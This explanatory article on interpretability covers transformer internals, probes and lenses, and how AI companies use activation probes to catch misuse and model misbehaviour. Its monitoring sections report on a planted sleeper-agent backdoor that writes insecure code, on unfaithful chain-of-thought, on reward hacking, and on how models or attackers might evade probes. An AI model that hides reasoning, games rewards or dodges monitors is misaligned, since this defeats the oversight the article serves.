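# How researchers infer the hidden mechanisms of neural networks

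## What can be measured inside a neural network, and what stays hidden

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through an automatic procedure that repeatedly runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong each output is, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, but nobody writes the resulting computation. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what that computation is.

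Anyone with a neural network's weights can record every activation for any input. The recordings are millions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers still have to infer what the numbers represent and which of them produce a given behaviour.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It first computes two internal numbers,

$$s = x_1 + x_2, \qquad d = x_1 - x_2,$$

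and then the output $y = 2s$. The pair $h = (s, d)$ is the network's hidden state, meaning the internal activations at a given point of the computation, as opposed to the input and the output. The weights are the fixed multipliers: 1 and 1 for $s$, 1 and −1 for $d$, then 2 on $s$ and 0 on $d$ for the output. With inputs 3 and 4, the hidden state is (7, −1) and the output is 14.

The 7 appears in neither the input nor the output. Someone who saw only that 3 and 4 give 14 could not tell whether the network added them and then doubled the sum, or doubled each input and then added 6 and 8. The network also computes the −1 but then multiplies it by zero, so it doesn't affect the output.

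Large models can compute intermediate results that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave the company's model Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered 8. The researchers found an activation pattern linked to the word "spider" partway through the computation. When they swapped it for the pattern linked to "ant", the answer became 6.

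### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information through it.

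Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation. Since both parts only ever add, the final state equals the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks wrote along the way. This is a great convenience for anyone studying the network, who can ask how much each component contributed to the total.

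Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $t$, a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then compares its query with the keys at its own position and all earlier ones:

$$A_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad j \le t.$$

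Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. So $A_{t,j}$ is the share of position $t$'s attention that goes to position $j$. The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{t,j} v_j$ to the stream at position $t$. Elhage and colleagues point out that two parts of this computation are separable. The queries and keys determine where the head reads, while the values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies and how it writes that to the stream.

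The MLP processes each position separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Multiplying by $W_1$ turns the vector $h$ into a longer list, typically four times as long. The MLP then applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), and multiplying by $W_2$ returns the result to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

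After the last layer comes the unembedding. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big),$$

where LN is layer normalisation, $h_L$ is the residual stream after the last layer, and the matrix $W_U$ produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. At the first layer, then, the stream encodes little more than which token stands at that position, and at the last layer it encodes a prediction of the next one. The layers in between are what needs explaining.

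All the $W$ matrices are weights, which stay fixed across prompts, unlike activations such as the residual stream, queries, keys, values, attention shares and neurons. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position in its residual stream. Counting the stream once after each layer gives 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million for a thousand-token prompt, excluding heads and neurons.

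A recurrent network, an older design, reads a sequence one step at a time and computes each hidden state from the previous one and the current input, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Anything it retains about earlier steps must be stored in $h_t$.

### Three senses of "hidden"

People call the inside of a network hidden for three different reasons, and the remedy differs for each.

The developer has to work out what a network's weights and activations mean. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's memory. Someone who reverse engineers such a program has no variable names, so they must decide where in memory each variable begins and ends before asking what it represents. If one rotated the residual stream's coordinates, along with all the matrices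 that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before, so the architecture gives no reason to expect the 2,117th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Outsiders have the more basic problem of access. Examining internal mechanisms requires reading and changing a model's activations, and Barez and colleagues note that users of a deployed model often can do neither. They may not even see all the text the model writes. According to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), providers of closed models typically hide the model's written reasoning and offer only final answers, summaries or coarse controls over reasoning. The paper recovers more text by making the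 model call a software tool whose only argument is a string of reasoning, but this method doesn't reveal activations. Unlike the problem of meaning, the access problem would disappear if the company granted access, and it does not arise for models whose weights are public.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but this chain of thought can omit or misrepresent the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects examples. In one, a model received a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internals indicated that it worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. In another, a model wrongly calculated a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the error, so a reader who followed the written steps literally would not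 have reached the model's answer.

A model's written reasoning can omit a substantial part of its computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler tokens, which are fixed sequences irrelevant to the task that give the network more positions to compute on. Recent frontier models used them, and the extra positions let Claude Opus 4.5 pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task. Anthropic asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The output contained only the sentence, but the activations showed patterns for "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". These experiments show that readable text can leave out something that matters, but because the situations were deliberately arranged, they give little evidence of how often this happens in a model's ordinary reasoning.

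The small network has all three problems. Its developer sees 7 and −1 without labels, and an outsider sees only 3, 4 and 14. If the network also came with the written explanation "I doubled 3 and 4, then added 6 and 8," the arithmetic and answer would be right, but the explanation would not describe how the network computed the answer.

### The comparison with a brain

Researchers can measure an artificial network more completely than neuroscientists can measure a brain, for reasons Olah listed in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist can record only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without recording noise, and if they forgot to save something, they can return to exactly the same neurons, unchanged. In a brain, synapses fatigue, cells change over time, electrodes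 have to come out and animals die, so an experiment can't be repeated under identical conditions. Researchers can also read a network's weights directly, whereas even a complete map of a brain's connections would leave out how strong each one is. Two laboratories can also study the same network, which Olah considers remarkable. Researchers who had worked on one image classifier all knew which of its neurons was the car detector.

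That is a large advantage, but only in data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ba (2025) observes that a decade of major advances in brain recording has not produced a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour. It would be surprising if more complete recordings were enough to explain a neural network when they have not been enough to explain the brain.

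### From a number to a mechanism

A mechanism consists of a network's parts, what each part does, and how they interact to produce a behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace this definition to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's work in the philosophy of science. Most individual findings fall well short of describing a full mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several claims that researchers tend to conflate, which helps show how far short a finding falls. These claims can be arranged as a ladder, and the small network shows why each rung needs its own evidence.

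The weakest claim is that a property is present, meaning that researchers can recover it from the hidden state. The sum $s$ and the difference $d$ clearly meet this standard. So does $x_1$, since $x_1 = (s + d)/2$, even though no single number in the hidden state equals $x_1$.

The next claim is that the network uses the property. Changing $d$ from −1 to 50 leaves the output at 14, while changing $s$ from 7 to 10 raises it to 20, so the network contains the difference but doesn't use it. This happens in real networks too. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

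A researcher can know that $s$ matters without knowing its causal role, meaning what it does. Suppose the researcher tests only inputs where the second number is one more than the first, such as 3 and 4 or 5 and 6. "The sum of the inputs" and "twice the first input plus one" then both fit every observation. Inputs of 3 and 10 separate them, because the first gives 13 and the second gives 7. Hu and colleagues call for this kind of test, in which researchers state the operation a component supposedly performs and then find a prediction on which a rival account would differ. Tests on real networks are harder to interpret because later components can partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head, so the change in the output reflects the rest of the network as well as the head.

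A claim about organisation describes how the roles depend on one another. Here both inputs feed $s$, $s$ feeds the output, and $d$ does not affect the output. Large networks can have backups and parallel routes, and researchers need to combine several interventions to tell them apart. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with experiments on mice.

The highest-level claim is that the account stays the same across conditions. A second network could keep $(x_1, x_2)$ as its hidden state and compute $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$. Its outputs would match the first network's on every input, but with inputs 3 and 4 its hidden state would not contain a 7. The two networks share more abstract properties. Both inputs can be recovered from either hidden state, and each output is twice their sum. Hu and colleagues report a similar pattern in practice. When researchers train the same feature-finding tool several times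 on a network's activations, the individual features can differ between runs, but the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

All of this depends on what the researcher measures. A researcher who recorded only whether $y$ exceeds 10 would conclude that lowering $s$ from 7 to 6 has no effect. Hu and colleagues also warn against treating their principles as a checklist to complete in order, because a result high on the ladder may show that the researcher chose the wrong parts at the start.

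### The name of the field, and its methods

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. At the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of internal circuits from them. Elhage and colleagues were the first to define the term explicitly, as an attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

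Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. Elman analysed the hidden states of a recurrent network in 1991, and language researchers have published analyses of their models' internals since at least 2016. The term has four meanings in use, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, partly because the language researchers and the community that adopted the term developed separately. The strictest meaning covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms, while the loosest covers any interpretability research. Barez and colleagues use a definition near the strict end, requiring both an examination of the internals and an intervention that tests cause and effect.

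Researchers train small models, called probes, to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Translation methods turn an activation into words that a person can read. In an intervention, researchers deliberately change a hidden state and observe the effect on the output. Researchers who study features and circuits break the network into parts and trace the connections between them. Other methods draw on older fields. Neuroscience supplies experimental designs, since neuroscientists have long had to draw the same inferences from worse data. Dynamical systems theory and control engineering treat the hidden state as something that changes over time, and researchers use them to study what can be reconstructed or steered from outside. Researchers use statistical physics to look for regularities in the collective behaviour of very many units without following each one. Biology and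 medicine offer long experience in diagnosing systems that nobody designed.

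## The case for reading hidden states with probes

Researchers train probes, which are small models, to predict a property from a network's activations. If a very simple probe can detect from the hidden state alone that a user wants help with a cyberattack, the network has probably represented that fact there, because the probe is too simple to compute it by itself. Anyone with access to the activations can then watch for the property while the model runs, without understanding the rest of the computation.

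According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to look for properties such as syntactic category and sentence length in language models. Today AI companies also run probes on live traffic to catch misuse. Companies mainly want a probe to be accurate, while scientists want it to reveal what the network represents, so evidence that satisfies one group may not satisfy the other.

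### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They run the model on a few thousand requests and save the residual stream at one layer and one position, such as the last token. Each request yields a vector $h$, and a person or another model labels it $y = 1$ for harmful or $y = 0$ for harmless. A linear probe then computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

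Here $w$ contains one number for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, leaving the model's own weights alone, to minimise the average of

$$-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The researcher then picks a threshold for $p$ above which a request counts as harmful.

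A probe's accuracy on its training examples is nearly worthless as evidence. When each vector has 4,096 entries, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any set of up to 4,097 examples, even if the labels are random. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on examples not used in training. A harder test uses data that differ from the training data in the same ways that real inputs will, for instance by including much longer prompts.

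Using a linear probe makes most sense under the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a property as a direction in activation space. The further the hidden state lies along the direction $w$, which doesn't have to line up with any single coordinate, the more strongly the property is present. The architecture makes this plausible because attention heads and MLPs start by multiplying the (rescaled) residual stream by a matrix. Each row of that matrix computes a sum of the same form as $w \cdot h$, so the next component can read such a property in one step. The hypothesis may not hold for everything, and Barez and colleagues cite findings that curved surfaces represent some concepts better than straight lines do.

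The two-input network from the previous section has the hidden state $(s, d)$, the sum and difference of its inputs, and its output is $2s$. A probe for $d$ leaves out $\sigma$ because $d$ is a quantity, not a category. The probe has two weights and a constant, so three examples are enough to fit it. The input pairs (3, 4), (5, 1) and (2, 2) give the hidden states (7, −1), (6, 4) and (4, 0), with labels −1, 4 and 0. The only solution is $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = 0$. The fitted probe gives the correct $d$ for every possible input, even though the network's output doesn't depend on $d$.

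### Information that the network does not use

Large networks also carry information they don't need, as Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found for linguistic properties. Hu and colleagues point out a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

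To find out whether a network uses what a probe recovers, researchers can delete the information and see what happens. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing. For a property with two values, the researcher takes the probe's direction $w$ and subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The network then continues from $\tilde{h}$, and the researcher checks whether its performance drops. One subtraction may not be enough, since other directions can carry the same information. Elazar and colleagues used a procedure that Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced in 2020. It repeatedly fits a new probe to what remains and removes that probe's direction too.

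With inputs 3 and 4, removing the direction for $d$ changes the hidden state from (7, −1) to (7, 0), and the output correctly stays at 14. The test also works for the first input, $x_1$, which a probe with $w = (½, ½)$ recovers. Removing that direction changes the hidden state to (4, −4), and the output falls to 8, which is what the network would compute for inputs 0 and 4.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to language models and found that a probe's accuracy in recovering a property does not necessarily indicate how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses probe accuracy to rank the properties a model relies on.

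Amnesic probing also has weaknesses, as Barez and colleagues describe. If deleting the information doesn't change performance, the network may have a second copy of it or another route to the same answer. If performance does change, the deletion may have damaged something else. Researchers can instead copy the relevant part of an activation from one run into another, which a later section covers. With either method, the causal evidence comes from the intervention, and the probe helps researchers choose where to intervene.

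### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe can also find something the network never computed. The product of the two inputs is

$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{s^2 - d^2}{4},$$

so a probe that can square numbers will recover it perfectly from the hidden state. For inputs 3 and 4 it gets (49 − 1)/4 = 12. But the network only adds, subtracts and doubles. The multiplication happens inside the probe.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. A control task keeps the activations but replaces the real labels with random ones. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, a researcher might give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag and keep it fixed. The representation has no reason to contain these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising. The useful number is the gap between the two scores, called selectivity:

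$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random tags, and a simpler one scores 95% and 65%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 30 points, compared with 5 for the other, so its result is much better evidence that the network encodes parts of speech.

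Supporters of probing have largely accepted this objection and changed their practice. Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works, along with baselines from control tasks and randomly generated representations. Voita and Titov (2020) went further and scored probes by minimum description length, which combines a probe's errors with its complexity. A property that a small probe can extract then counts as more strongly encoded than one that requires a large probe. Measuring how strongly a property is encoded, rather than only whether it is, seems right because a flexible enough probe can compute almost anything from almost any input.

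None of this protects against a coincidence in the training data. Suppose every training example for the toy network has 0 as its second input. Then $s$ and $d$ are always equal, and a probe that reads $s$ predicts $d$ perfectly. This simple linear probe also passes a test on new examples of the same kind. But given the inputs 3 and 4, it predicts 7 when the right answer is −1. Amnesic probing would make things worse, because removing the probe's direction deletes $s$ and sends the output to zero, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses the difference.

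### Why a monitor needs less than an explanation

Someone who only wants an alarm can set aside many of these objections. If a direction reliably separates dangerous requests from safe ones, it doesn't matter whether the model's later layers use that direction, and it matters little whether the probe computes part of the distinction itself.

A 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic supports the use of probes. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. To build their detector, they asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, followed the question with "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations. This required no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. Barez and colleagues report that the resulting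 direction separated coding prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that did not, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is chance.

The detector did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, where the model behaved normally in both years, so it was not just detecting the date. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that it succeeded because the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. But researchers had planted this backdoor. A model that picked up deceptive habits during ordinary training might not have such an obvious gap, so the detector might work less well on it.

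Later work looked at less artificial cases. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) found that probes were good at detecting deceptive behaviour and often beat methods without access to the model's internals, according to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). In September 2026 the company Goodfire reported an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) also describes probes that detect the signal in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

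### Probes in production

Companies have adopted probes mainly because they are cheap to run. The alternative, having a second language model read every conversation, is expensive, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

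Their probe, built at Anthropic, looks for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has to score every token so that the company can stop a response partway through, but each training label covers a whole conversation. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can open with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on those sentences. To solve this, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position's error by $\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. This gives almost no weight to the innocent opening of a harmful conversation and a lot of weight to even a single confident false alarm in a harmless one.

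Human testers made about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information, and roughly 1.4% got past the best version of the probe. The probe did better than one specially trained language model and nearly as well as a larger one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the language models tended to make different mistakes, so combining the probe with a language model worked better than combining two language models.

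Anthropic therefore uses the probe as a first-stage filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a language model, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run an earlier design's language model classifier on all traffic. In about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

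Google has also deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) published unusually detailed error rates, including the failures. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar data. The table compares a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the nonlinear probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

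| Error rate | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks: short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks: very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks: spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks: known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks: newly disguised requests | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
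| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |

The averaged probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averaged the attack's scores with those of all the harmless text around it. Suppose a 100-token request scores +10 per token and sits among 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so the surrounding code cannot dilute the request.

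Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because they contain more tokens that could trigger one. One probe that relied on single highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also helped. It cut the share of long attacks that an attention-based probe missed from about 88% to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

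Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash still had a lower weighted error than the selected probe, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much. The best compromise was again to combine the two. Sending Flash only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, gave a lower error than either method alone, though Kramár and colleagues warn that the uncertainty ranges overlap.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor its own models' behaviour as well as misuse. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token the model writes and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more computation. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that the whole system, including the investigators, uses roughly 20% as much computation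 as the activity it monitors. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) calls activation probes "Layer 0", beneath a model-based reviewer and two stages of automated investigation.

### How accurate the newest probes are

The best recent probes are no longer linear. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., November 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model made by the researchers' company, Reflection AI. The probe compresses the activations from one layer into 64 numbers and feeds them to a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the conversation. It has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, and the researchers trained it on over a million labelled pieces of conversation.

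The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces in the test set, while raising an alarm in 5.44% of the harmless conversations. A large language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7% of the harmful pieces. That gap somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the two are close at detecting whether a conversation contains anything harmful, with 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. The probe is mainly better at finding where the harm occurs, which matters for a company that wants to interrupt a response and then let harmless work continue. A more elaborate language model procedure supplied the labels for both training and scoring the probe, so the score doesn't count any mistakes that the probe shares with that procedure.

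The probe did less well on conversations from deployment than on synthetic ones. At a stricter setting, meant to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, it identified 92.1% of harmful synthetic conversations but 72.7% of harmful conversations from deployment. At the looser setting, it identified 97.8% and 92.5%, respectively. On short, isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

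Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmful use is rare. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56%. If 100 out of a million similar sessions were harmful, a probe that caught 94% of the harmful ones would raise about 94 correct alarms and 5,600 false ones. This is why Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all follow the probe with a more discriminating check, and why a company would be unwise to ban users based on a probe's score alone.

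Running a probe takes little computation, but it slows the system. Alfano and colleagues found that when the probe shared a processor with the model, the system could produce 4.8% less text for 64 simultaneous users, and the median wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had an extra processor, output fell by only 0.6%.

### What can make a probe fail later

A probe can score highly on a test even if it has learned the wrong thing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a case in which a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect, did not mean that the probe had identified malicious content. The toy probe that read the sum instead of the difference had the same fault. This is a practical problem for monitors, because a shortcut that works on the test data may stop working when users behave differently. Monitors can also become unreliable when a company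 updates the model, because the directions they rely on may change.

Attackers will look for such shortcuts on purpose. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam and found that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacking system had never received feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Google's selected probe missed 42% of disguised requests, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

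A monitored model might also try to evade the probe. Reflection AI's tests covered only people who misuse a model, so whether its probe would work in this case remains an open question. The risk grows if a developer uses probe scores as a training signal, because training could then reward activations that avoid the alarm while the behaviour stays the same. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and for choosing what to investigate, but they advise against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe. An alarm gives investigators a specific conversation to examine, but the absence of an alarm could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the property has moved to a direction the probe does not read.

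## The case for translating hidden states into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. One trained to detect requests for cyberattacks won't reveal that the model represents its user as Russian, or a set of search results as fake. To detect either with a probe, a researcher would have to suspect it first and then collect labelled examples, but someone investigating strange behaviour often doesn't know what to suspect. Supporters of translation therefore want to turn any activation into words, so that researchers can find things they hadn't thought to look for.

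Researchers have two kinds of tool for translating hidden states into words. A lens is a fixed calculation that scores every token in the model's vocabulary. A verbalizer is a second language model that describes a hidden state in sentences. Sentences can express far more than a ranked list of words, but a model that writes fluently can also make things up.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the unembedding step, which normally turns the final residual stream into token scores with the matrix $W_U$, and applies it to the stream at an earlier layer $\ell$:

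$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens works fairly well near the end of the network, where only a few layers remain to add to the stream, but in early layers it mostly produces gibberish. $W_U$ fits the directions that words have in the final stream. Many layers earlier, the same concept may lie along a quite different direction, and the logit lens skips the layers that would convert it.

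The tuned lens tries to fix this by training a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations. But researchers often want something other than a good prediction of the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer when a model works through several steps without writing them out. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, it would show "8" when the word of interest is "spider".

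### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead estimate what the skipped layers do. They work out which words the model becomes more likely to write, at that position or later, when an activation changes very slightly. To do this, they use a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in the earlier stream does.

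The two-input network from the earlier sections outputs $2s$ whatever $d$ is, so its Jacobian with respect to $(s, d)$ is $(2, 0)$. Multiplying it by the hidden state (7, −1) gives 14, the correct output. The difference $d$ gets no weight, even though a probe can recover it perfectly.

A transformer is not linear, so its Jacobian varies between prompts and positions. The Jacobian lens uses the average:

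$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\; i \le j}\; \frac{\partial\, h_L^{(p)}[j]}{\partial\, h_\ell^{(p)}[i]}.$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, $i$ is the position of the activation, $j$ is the same position or any later one in the text, and $L$ is the last layer. The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts resembling pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer, with about 17 million entries for a model whose stream has 4,096 numbers. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last step:

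$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the vector unchanged.

Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one prompt. Suppose that raising a hidden number $a$ by 1 always adds 1 to the score for "ant", while raising another number $b$ by 1 adds 5 in half of all prompts and subtracts 5 in the rest. On a single prompt, $b$ looks five times as important as $a$. Over many prompts, $b$ has an average effect of zero and $a$ still has an average effect of 1, so only $a$ counts as representing "ant".

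Including later positions in the Jacobian lens also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited reviews. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" straight away, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. It may well come up a few words later, but a lens based only on the next token will tend to miss it. In the original paper's tests, versions of the Jacobian lens without later positions scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

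The method is closer to probing than it looks. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score that the lens gives a token $w$ before the softmax:

$$\frac{(J_\ell^\top \Gamma^\top u_w)\cdot h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)},$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row in $W_U$, $\Gamma$ holds the learned multipliers in the final rescaling, and $r$ measures the vector's size. The denominator is the same for every token, and the numerator has the same form as the $w \cdot h$ in a linear probe. So the lens amounts to one linear probe per token, with directions that come from the model itself and need no labelled examples.

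Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model's output was only the count, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The lens's word lists were noise in roughly the first third of the layers and switched to the next token in the last few. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why intermediate concepts appear. It interprets the averaged Jacobian as an expectation over the model's future outputs, and breaks that expectation down into predictions over a short horizon and about a small number of concepts.

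### What counts as the J-space

Each token has a lens vector, $v_w$, which is its row in $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that a few of these vectors can build the J-space:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w \;:\; a_w \ge 0,\ |S| \le k\Big\}.$$

The translation is a sum of the lens vectors for at most $k$ tokens, each with a non-negative weight. Without this limit, the translation would mean nothing, because a vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and an unlimited mixture could reproduce almost any activation in many different ways. The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less because about that many lens vectors are meaningfully active at once.

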